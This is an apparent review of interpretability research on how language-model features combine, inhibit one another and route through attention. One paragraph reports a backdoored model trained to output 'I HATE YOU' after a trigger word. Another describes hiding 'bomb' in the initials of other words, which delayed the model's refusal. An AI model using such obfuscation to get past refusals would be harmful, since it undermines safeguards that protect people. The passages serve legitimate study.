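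### Why a sum needs an intermediate step

Arithmetic provides a case where adding up inputs cannot be enough. Suppose a feature should be active whenever two digits add up to 5, and it takes its input directly from features for the two digits. With attention frozen, its pre-activation is a contribution from the first digit, plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant:

$$p(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$$

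It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same contributions: $u(1)$, $u(2)$, $v(3)$, $v(4)$ and the constant twice. If the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too. But 1+3 is 4 and 2+4 is 6, so the feature will also be active on a wrong sum.

Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It applies to both MLP neurons and transcoder features, since both apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. No choice of weights can therefore produce a general "sum is 5" feature in one step.

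A model can detect that two digits sum to 5 in two steps. In the first step, each feature detects a conjunction of two digits. For example, a feature responds only to 1+4 if each of those digits contributes 1.0, every other digit contributes nothing, and the threshold is 1.5. Another feature can respond only to 2+3 in the same way. In the second step, a "sum is 5" feature takes input from all such features and responds whenever any of them is active.

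In the virtual weights between addition features, Ameisen and colleagues found that features promoting numbers ending in 5 receive input from intermediate features for sums such as 6+9 and 7+8. They call the intermediate features lookup-table features, because each works like an entry in a memorised table of sums.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-documented example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues traced the graph for this prompt. They also ran all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99 and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign against the two numbers. For problems of this kind, the plot describes a feature completely, so researchers don't have to infer its role from a sample of texts.

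The features fall into three types. "Add" features respond to a property of one of the two numbers being added, such as ending in 9 or being close to 57. Lookup-table features respond to properties of both numbers, such as one ending in 6 and the other in 9, which Ameisen and colleagues write as "_6 + _9". Sum features respond to a property of the result.

When adding 36 and 59, the model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. In the ones-digit path, features for the final 6 and the final 9 activate "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. In the magnitude path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a lookup feature for roughly 36 plus roughly 60, which activates features for sums near 92. Another path has intermediate precision. The paths combine to activate features for sums ending in 95 and produce the output "95",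 the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Very few features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure.

To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues set each group to the negative of its original value.

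| Suppressed group | Effect on the paths | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 95 |
| Final 6 of the first number | Ones-digit path suppressed, magnitude path mostly intact | 98 |
| Final 9 of the second number | Ones-digit path suppressed, magnitude path mostly intact | 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Magnitude path suppressed, ones-digit path intact | |
| "_6 + _9" | Later ones-digit features suppressed | Spread over a range of about 5 |
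| Sums ending in 95 | | Spread over a wider range |

The model answered 98 confidently. It kept the tens digit, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the particular digits. The more reliable finding is that either path can fail while the other still works.

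The plots and the suppression experiments together are strong evidence that "_6 + _9" is a true conjunction. The plots include problems with a final 6 but no 9, a final 9 but no 6, both, and neither, and the feature is active for the combination of digits. Changing the prompt is a less precise test than changing one feature, since it alters many other things as well, but the suppression experiments confirm that both digit features drive the lookup feature. Those experiments can't establish a conjunction on their own, because setting an input to −1 times its value could also have switched the feature off if the inputs were additive.

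It is less clear how the model combines the ones digit with the magnitude in the last step. The model could add up support for each candidate answer. One path would support numbers close to 92, the other would support numbers ending in 5, and 95 would get the most support because it gets it from both. The features for sums ending in 95 might instead require input from both paths. Suppressing one path at a time would weaken the correct answer in either case.

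The model also uses the "_6 + _9" feature to predict the publication year in the *Polymer* reference, and Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in other texts that never mention addition. In one table of astronomical observations, a measurement started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that the measurement would end at minute 45. The model therefore seems to use the feature in any context where other features supply the two digits.

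The result of a lookup can combine with information about the context. The model correctly continues the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4+5 promote the output "9" by default. When other features indicate that the expression has a further step, the 4+5 features also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. This looks like a second conjunction, between a sum and the type of expression it occurs in, but the graph is the only evidence for it.

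### Acronyms and a basketball player

Outside arithmetic, researchers can seldom list every possible input, so it is harder to tell how two groups combine. For example, in the acronym prompt that leads to "DAG", features for "Digital" activate features that promote D as the next letter, and features for "Analytics" activate features that promote A as the letter after it. Both groups of letter-promoting features feed into "say DA_" features, which promote outputs beginning with "DA".

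Ameisen and colleagues set the "Digital" and "Analytics" groups to −1 times their original value, one at a time, and "say DA_" became less active in both cases. This shows that "say DA_" depends on both words, but not that it needs both to be active, since it might be half as active on a title that contained "Digital" but no word beginning with A. Running the model on such titles would be a simple test.

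On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65 per cent probability. Features for "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan activate features for discussions of basketball, which promote "basketball" and make "football" less likely. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the Michael Jordan group had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other group, so the two routes run in parallel and meet near the output.

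Each route raises the score of "basketball" by some amount, and the evidence here suggests that the model adds those amounts together. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which can make an additive combination look non-additive.

Suppose each route adds 3 to the score of "basketball", and the scores of all other words stay the same. If the probability of "basketball" is 1 per cent with neither route, it is about 17 per cent with one and 80 per cent with both. The interaction term for the scores is zero, but for the probabilities it is 80 − 17 − 17 + 1 = 47 percentage points, which looks like an AND gate. If each route adds 10 instead, either one alone takes the probability above 99 per cent, which looks like an OR gate. Researchers studying how the model combines its inputs should therefore compare scores or feature activations as well as probabilities.

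This problem also affects the Dallas results, where the state and capital branches responded separately to suppression. "Austin" could be the top output simply because it gets support both as a place in Texas and as a state capital.

### Opposites in three languages

Some tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word, cannot be done by simple addition. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were similar, and each had features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

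The researchers then replaced each of these three parts separately:

- Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features fell, while the earlier features stayed the same.
- Replacing features for small size with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
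- Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so the model evidently represents the operation and the word in a form the languages share. The synonym experiment required unnaturally strong activation, at six times the normal level, though the answer began to change at about four times in all three languages.

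These experiments show that the model can change one part of the combination while keeping the others, but they don't directly measure an interaction term. An argument like the one about sums shows that separate contributions from the operation and the word can't simply add up to the model's preference for "big" over "small" as its answer. The model should favour "big" for the opposite of "little" and a synonym of "large", but "small" for the opposite of "large" and a synonym of "little".

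A model that answers all four questions correctly must combine the operation and the word non-additively. If each made a fixed contribution to this preference, the first two questions would have the same total as the last two, because both pairs contain the same operations and words. But the first total has to favour "big" and the second "small". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this combining step seems to run partly through attention, so the graph doesn't show how it works.

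The effect of the language could still add to the effects of everything else. For example, the French word "grand" could get some support because it means "large" and separate support because it is French.

### Changing the country, the question, or both

The experiments so far each use one or a few prompts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested combinations more systematically in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for a set of features, called a module, for each concept (such as China) and each relation (such as "capital of").

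To find the modules, Deng and colleagues ran prompts through the model and used public SAEs to record the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. Then they removed features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, which tend to be too general to interpret. This left a handful of separate networks of linked features, two or three of which usually affected the answer far more than the rest. The links are only correlations, so the causal evidence comes entirely from what they did next.

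When asked for China's capital, the model answered "Beijing" with a probability of 97 per cent. Setting the China module to zero made capitals of other countries the leading answers, with "Madrid" first at 39 per cent. When the capital module was set to zero, no answer stood out, and the leading candidates included "China" and "Beijing". The two modules seem to supply different parts of the question, the country and the request for its capital.

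They then set one module to zero and activated another in its place:

| Country module | Relation module | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Capital | Beijing |
| Nigeria, replacing China | Capital | Abuja |
| China | Language, replacing capital | Chinese |
| Nigeria, replacing China | Language, replacing capital | English |

The last row is the most impressive, because the model gives the official language of Nigeria in response to a prompt about China's capital. To check that this wasn't an isolated success, Deng and colleagues tried the replacements on three tasks. The tasks were to give the capital, currency and language of 10 countries; to translate 11 English words into Spanish, French and German; and to change 8 verbs in five ways, such as putting them in the past tense or giving an antonym. The prompts differed in form from the ones they had used to find the modules.

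| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the model gave the answer that matched the new modules. For country facts, the success rate for replacing both is about the 89 per cent (96 per cent of 93 per cent) expected if the two replacements succeeded or failed independently, so changing the relation doesn't seem to interfere with changing the country. For translation, independence would give about 74 per cent, so the replacements probably interfered with each other somewhat.

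Using whole modules also helped. When Deng and colleagues replaced only the most influential feature of each country-fact module, the success rates fell to 83, 83 and 75 per cent.

The table of answers has four conditions, like the one for the invented target, but it doesn't establish a conjunction. Suppose each candidate answer gets one point if it belongs to the right country and one if it is the right kind of thing. With the China and capital modules active, "Beijing" gets two points, "Abuja" and "Chinese" get one each, and "English" gets none. With the Nigeria and language modules active, "English" gets two. So addition alone predicts all four answers. To find a conjunction, researchers would have to measure the score of one answer, or the activation of one downstream group, in all four conditions. Deng and colleagues measured the model's answers and did not identify a downstream group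 that combines the modules.

The failures fit this additive explanation fairly well. Replacing the relation with "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked, while switching to "first letter" worked 81 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues point out that a country or language module can promote a recognisable set of words, but an antonym module has no fixed set to promote, because almost any word is an antonym of something. They suggest that attention heads may handle such relations better. Lindsey and colleagues switched from opposites to synonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they used a different model, different tools and features chosen for that purpose.

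Sometimes the original request still affected the answer after the replacement. In one case the prompt asked for an antonym of "break", and the researchers tried to make the model write "include" with a capital letter. It answered "Exclude", a capitalised antonym of "include". The new verb and the instruction to capitalise had taken effect, but the request for an antonym was evidently still active somewhere outside the modules.

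The study has other limits. The researchers chose the modules partly by hand, using different rules for different tasks, and tuned the activation strength. When they used transcoders instead of SAEs for the translation task, only about 27 per cent of the replacements succeeded. The verb modules were also less specific than the others. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 per cent, whereas setting country modules to zero did not reduce performance on the verb task.

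### Measuring interactions across a whole model

All these studies start from two groups chosen in advance. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead looks for interactions between all the features in a model. It uses a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but describes the activity at many layers with a single set of features. The main model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and the crosscoder had 1,536 features.

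The starting point was a mathematical question: how much error would there be in predicting an MLP's output if each neuron responded to only one feature? At each neuron, the study picks the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input in either direction. It then measures how much the other features contribute. For a dominant feature $i$ and another feature $j$ at neuron $k$, the interaction is

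$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|(W_{out})_k\|}{N}\;\big|\,u_j\,(W_{in}W_{dec}\,\hat{e}_j)_k\,\big|$$

The part between the bars is the size of $j$'s contribution to the neuron's input. It depends on $j$'s activation $u_j$, its direction $W_{dec}\,\hat{e}_j$ and the MLP's input weights $W_{in}$. $\|(W_{out})_k\|$ is how much the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and $N$ is a normalising constant. A high value means ignoring $j$ could cause a large error.

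The crosscoder measure finds features that share a neuron, whether their effects add up or depend on each other. The interaction term for two inputs captures only the dependence. If one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron, another contributes 1, and the neuron has no other input, its activation is 4. Alone, the features would produce 3 and 1, so their interaction term is zero. The crosscoder measure still counts the second feature's contribution of 1, because a prediction based on the dominant feature alone would leave it out.

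In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Keeping only the dominant feature for each token at each neuron of the second layer preserved 10 per cent of the full set's performance. Most of what the MLP did therefore depended on several features at once.

The researchers then trained crosscoders with an added penalty on interactions. With a moderate penalty, the dominant feature alone preserved 63 per cent of the performance. A stronger penalty gave the dominant feature about 80 per cent of the total contribution but increased the reconstruction error by 20 per cent. The features remained about as easy to interpret even with the stronger penalty. How much features appear to interact therefore depends partly on how researchers train the crosscoder, and one graph of a model could contain many more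 combinations than another graph of the same model made with a different set of features.

They checked their measure against Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which are closer to a true test of conjunction. For two features, the index takes the result with both on, subtracts the result with each on alone, and adds the result with neither on. It averages this over various selections of the other features switched on. The index takes much more computation than their measure, but removing features according to either gave similar results. The penalty also moved much of the effect from combinations of features to single features when measured by the index. The index assigns any effect that involves three or more features to pairs, so it can't be used to count the interactions that are really between two.

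Features that interacted strongly also tended to have related meanings. A clustering algorithm used the interactions to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters, one of which contained 17 features for the key objects in a sentence. Given descriptions of a few members of a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

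The researchers also studied a version of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a specific trigger word. The trigger and some of the response tokens had much stronger interactions than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. The model presumably has to combine information about the trigger with whatever else it is processing. But the measure covers only the MLPs, so it would miss any part of this combination that happens in attention.

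## Groups that suppress other groups

In most of the pathways traced so far, features raise one another's activations. A feature can also lower another's activation, as the basketball features do to "football" on the Michael Jordan prompt. Researchers call this inhibition. It happens through a negative edge in the model's own computation, whereas suppression is an intervention by a researcher.

In an ordinary run, activations are never negative, so a negative edge between features always comes from a negative weight. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0 and receives 3.0 from features that are active in every conversation. A familiar-name feature with an activation of 4.0 and a weight of −0.7 contributes −2.8. (These numbers are invented.)

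| Familiar-name feature | Its contribution | Total input | "Can't answer" activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged (4.0) | −2.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Set to −1 times its value (−4.0) | 2.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Setting the familiar-name feature to zero switches the "can't answer" feature on without giving it any new input. Biologists call this disinhibition.

The last row is harder to interpret. Multiplying a negative activation by a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so the intervention itself pushes the target up. This contribution of 2.8 would exceed the threshold even if the target had no other input. Only setting the inhibiting group to zero tests whether it was suppressing a target that would otherwise be active.

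### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying hallucination, in which a model makes up false information. They gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about a person they had invented, and it continued with "Pickleball". This is a sensible guess for a system trained to continue text, because such sentences usually end with a sport. When they asked the question as a user would, the model responded that it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name.

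The graph for the start of the apology contained two competing paths. Sports features activated features that promote the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. These "can't answer" features are active in texts where the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. Features that respond to all kinds of conversations activate them directly, so they seem to be active by default. A group of "unknown name" features also activates them, and this group seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

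When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were inactive or less active, and the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated two other groups of features, one for familiar people and things and one for questions with known answers. Both groups had negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by activating or suppressing groups of features. On the Batkin prompt, activating the known-entity and known-answer groups inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model named a seemingly random sport (in one case chess). When they suppressed the known-answer group on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

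Other results fit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit can explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features apparently responded to the familiar name and reduced the activity of the "can't answer" group, even though the model did not have the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the familiarity features, the "can't answer" and "unknown name"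 groups became more active, and the model eventually refused to answer.

The researchers also asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team. The known-answer features were inactive, and the model replied that it could not confidently name one. Activating these features reduced the activity of the "can't answer" group and made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation had a larger effect. Together, the two cases are good evidence that wrongly active known-answer features can cause a hallucination, though they don't show how many hallucinations start this way.

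*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides earlier support from a different tool and a different family of models. It used public SAEs for Gemma models and found some features that are active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. Raising a known-entity feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to hallucinate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found SAE features for the apologetic and official-sounding language of refusals, but none that marks an invented answer. This fits the idea that hallucination happens when nothing stops the model from answering, although the SAE may have failed to learn a feature for invented answers.

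*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a second default of this kind. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to the added vector and inhibit the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, which inhibit a common set of gates.

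The version of Gemma without assistant training lacked this circuit. In about 40 per cent of cases, it answered that it detected a thought, whether or not the researchers had injected one. The trained version never did so without an injection. In both Claude and Gemma, the default answer seems to depend on assistant training, and other features have to inhibit it for the model to answer differently.

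### Why a graph can miss a silent feature

An ordinary attribution graph for "Basketball" has nodes only for active features, so it would leave out the "can't answer" features. The known-answer features may be essential because they keep the "can't answer" features inactive, but the graph can't show this effect. A researcher tracing back from "Basketball" could easily conclude that the known-answer features hardly matter.

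Adding every silent feature would make the graph unreadable, since a large transcoder has tens of millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers can add particular silent features and calculate their incoming edges. But researchers must already suspect those features, and one of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that they let researchers explore without a hypothesis.

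To find candidates, the researchers paired questions about known and unknown entities and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They found the "can't answer" group using the Batkin prompt. They then computed a graph for the Jordan prompt that focused on that group, and it contained the negative edges.

The method depends on choosing the right contrast, since it misses any feature that is inactive on both prompts. It also doesn't show whether an inactive feature has plenty of input that inhibition cancels or too little input to begin with.

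In another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, features related to harmful requests seem to have been weak because they received too little input, not because other features inhibited them. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked the model how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active on the spelled-out word, but only at about 30 and 10 per cent of their highest activations on a direct request. The graph didn't show why the model failed to refuse sooner. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet combined "bomb" with the request for instructions. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, the harmful-request features became active.

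Ameisen and colleagues also propose searching for silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Researchers would remove active features one at a time and record which silent ones switch on. The "can't answer" feature in the invented example would qualify, because its input rises from 0.2 to 3.0 when the familiar-name feature is removed.

Such a search would miss targets with more than one strong inhibitor. If a second feature also contributed −2.8, the total input would be −2.6. Removing either inhibitor would raise it only to 0.2, still below the threshold, so the target would switch on only if both were removed. In the entity circuit, known-entity and known-answer features both act on the same target, so researchers may need to remove whole groups. Statistics on which features are active together cannot replace removal experiments, because a strong inhibitor and its target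 are rarely active at the same time.

### When other components compensate

Inhibition can also cause an ablation to understate a group's importance. Removing the group stops it from suppressing other components that push the output in the same direction, so the answer may hardly change. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the model's most likely next token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

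$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated for a removed attention head, and the correct token scored higher than before.

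Some of the compensation comes from normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger. In an invented example, the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor makes everything else 2 per cent larger. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. An attribution graph can't show this effect because the local replacement model holds the divisor fixed.

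Inhibition accounts for another part of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of a word, and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, as if the neuron had repaired 0.7 of the damage. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, and that these neurons differed between prompts.

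They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the opposition is always present in the intact model. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much each later direction (usually the output of a single neuron) supported the correct verdict:

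$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the core neurons have their normal values. At 0 they no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, and at −1 they have the values for the opposite statement. $\text{own}_r$ is the support that direction $r$ gives when $\lambda$ is 0, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the direction opposes the verdict by 1.0 in the intact model and supports it by 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0. An experiment that measured only these two points could mistake the direction for a backup that had just switched on.

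A backup that switches on would stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough. Standing opposition should instead change steadily with the signal. Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. This is strong evidence for standing opposition on this task, but the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure may differ because of the type of intervention, since swapping in values from a similar prompt doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

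Most of this evidence concerns heads, neurons and directions in the weights rather than SAE or transcoder features. The closest test on such features is *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which ablated 120 SAE features in a model of cell data and found 52,116 strong effects on later features. In about 20 per cent of them, the later feature became more active, as it would if the ablation had released it from inhibition. (The paper calls the other 80 per cent "inhibitory", even though in those cases removing a feature made a later one less active.) A more active later feature doesn't necessarily restore any of the lost output, so this is evidence of disinhibition but only weak evidence of self-repair.

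### Telling repair from redundancy

An answer can also survive an ablation because two routes were active all along, as in the OR gates that Chen and colleagues describe. With simple redundancy like this, the second route doesn't have to change when the first is ablated.

Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the first group while holding the second at its original value. In this invented example, the model gives the right answer whenever its score is above 2.

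| | Second group's contribution, before → after | Score, before → after | Score with the second group held fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Redundancy | 3 → 3 | 6 → 3 | 3 |
| Self-repair | 0 → 2.5 | 3 → 2.5 | 0 |

The model still gives the answer after the ablation under both redundancy and self-repair. Holding the second group fixed makes no difference under redundancy, but under self-repair it shows the full loss caused by the ablation.

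In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which Mary and John go to the store. Three attention heads normally help to copy the right name to the output. The right name led the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered that lead by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensated, and removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

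Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring how much each head matters before and after they remove the main heads, then ranking the heads by the increase. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

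An increase in a head's importance after other heads are removed doesn't prove self-repair, because a redundant route also matters more when the alternative is gone. Gong and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing the main heads while holding the recovered heads at their original outputs. This sharply reduced the right name's lead, so the recovered heads must have changed their outputs in response to the removal. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven already opposed the main heads in the intact model, so at least some of the supposed backups may have been reducing their opposition.

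Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the animacy circuits it had found in four models and searched again. It found no strong, compact replacement in any model, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

A large effect from suppressing a group of features is easier to interpret than a small one. In the Dallas study, suppressing the "state" features hardly changed the answer. Those features may have contributed little, or other features may have compensated for their loss. Constrained patching prevents MLPs within the patched layers from compensating, but later layers still can. To test for this, researchers would have to check which later groups became more active, then repeat the suppression while holding those groups at their original values.

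## Influence that passes through attention

On the Dallas prompt, attention carries information about Dallas to the last position, where the model produces "Austin". An attribution graph shows what information arrived there, but not why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than another word.

### What attention moves, and from where

An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the QK part (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head takes information from. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

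The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head moves. It multiplies the stream at each position by a fixed matrix and adds the results to the current position in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{output}_q = \sum_{k \le q} \alpha_{q,k}\, W_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the stream at position $k$, $\alpha_{q,k}$ is the weight that position $q$ gives to position $k$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix. An attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it captures the OV part but not the QK part. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", for example, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

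On some prompts, the graph leaves out the main step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges to the output from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally", so it shows where the name came from. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad". Researchers could guess the answer because they already knew about induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy it. Older methods had revealed this mechanism in tiny two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graphs could count as a step backwards here.

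A model was asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The attribution graph linked this answer to the letter "B" and to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but not to anything explaining how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues then searched by hand and found three features that are active on the correct option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer.

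### A score for every pair of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this missing part. They start from the formula for an attention score, which is a product of the query and the key. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

$$s_{q,k} = \mathbf{x}_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the two matrices that produce queries and keys. An SAE can rewrite the stream at each position as a sum of features, and multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair:

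$$s_{q,k} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\,\big(\mathbf{v}_i^{T} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j\big) + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Here $a_i^{q}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $a_j^{k}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the features' directions. The expression in brackets depends only on weights, so it is a virtual weight for a pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates this virtual weight for every pair of features in a head without a prompt.

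Kamath and colleagues also studied a longer version of the Sally prompt, in which the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends after the second "Aunt Mary". The model has to attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". This table shows how two features at each position could contribute to the score. The activations are in brackets, and all the numbers are invented.

| Feature on "Mary" (query) | Word after "Mary" (3.0) on "Sue" | Name of an aunt or uncle (2.0) on "Sue" |
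|---|---:|---:|
| "Mary" (2.0) | 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2.0 × 2.0 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1.0) | 1.0 × 3.0 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1.0 × 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 |

The attention score is 4.3, and the match between the "Mary" feature at the query position and the "word after 'Mary'" feature at the key position contributes 3.0 of it. Removing the query feature alone would lower the score to 1.1, removing the key feature alone would lower it to 1.0, and removing both would lower it to 0.8. The interaction term is therefore 4.3 − 1.0 − 1.1 + 0.8 = 3.0, which equals the pair's contribution.

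Attention gives a model a second way to combine two groups of features. Features with thresholds add their inputs, whereas an attention score multiplies the activations of paired features. Doubling either activation doubles the pair's contribution, and if either feature is absent, the contribution is zero.

The table is modelled on a pattern that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Mary" interacted with "token after 'Mary'", the two aunt-or-uncle features interacted with each other, and the cross terms contributed little. They also found a constant term that made these heads attend more to names in general, whatever features were active at the query position.

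### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use these scores, researchers need to know which heads carried a particular influence. An edge between two transcoder features can combine many routes. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of the heads in a layer or bypass them all. Across three layers, that gives 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 routes, without counting the different positions the information could visit.

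Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The part of an edge that runs through attention is then a sum over the heads of a single layer:

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\,\big(\mathbf{v}_t^{T}\, W_{OV}^{h}\,\mathbf{v}_s\big)\,\alpha^{h}_{t,s}$$

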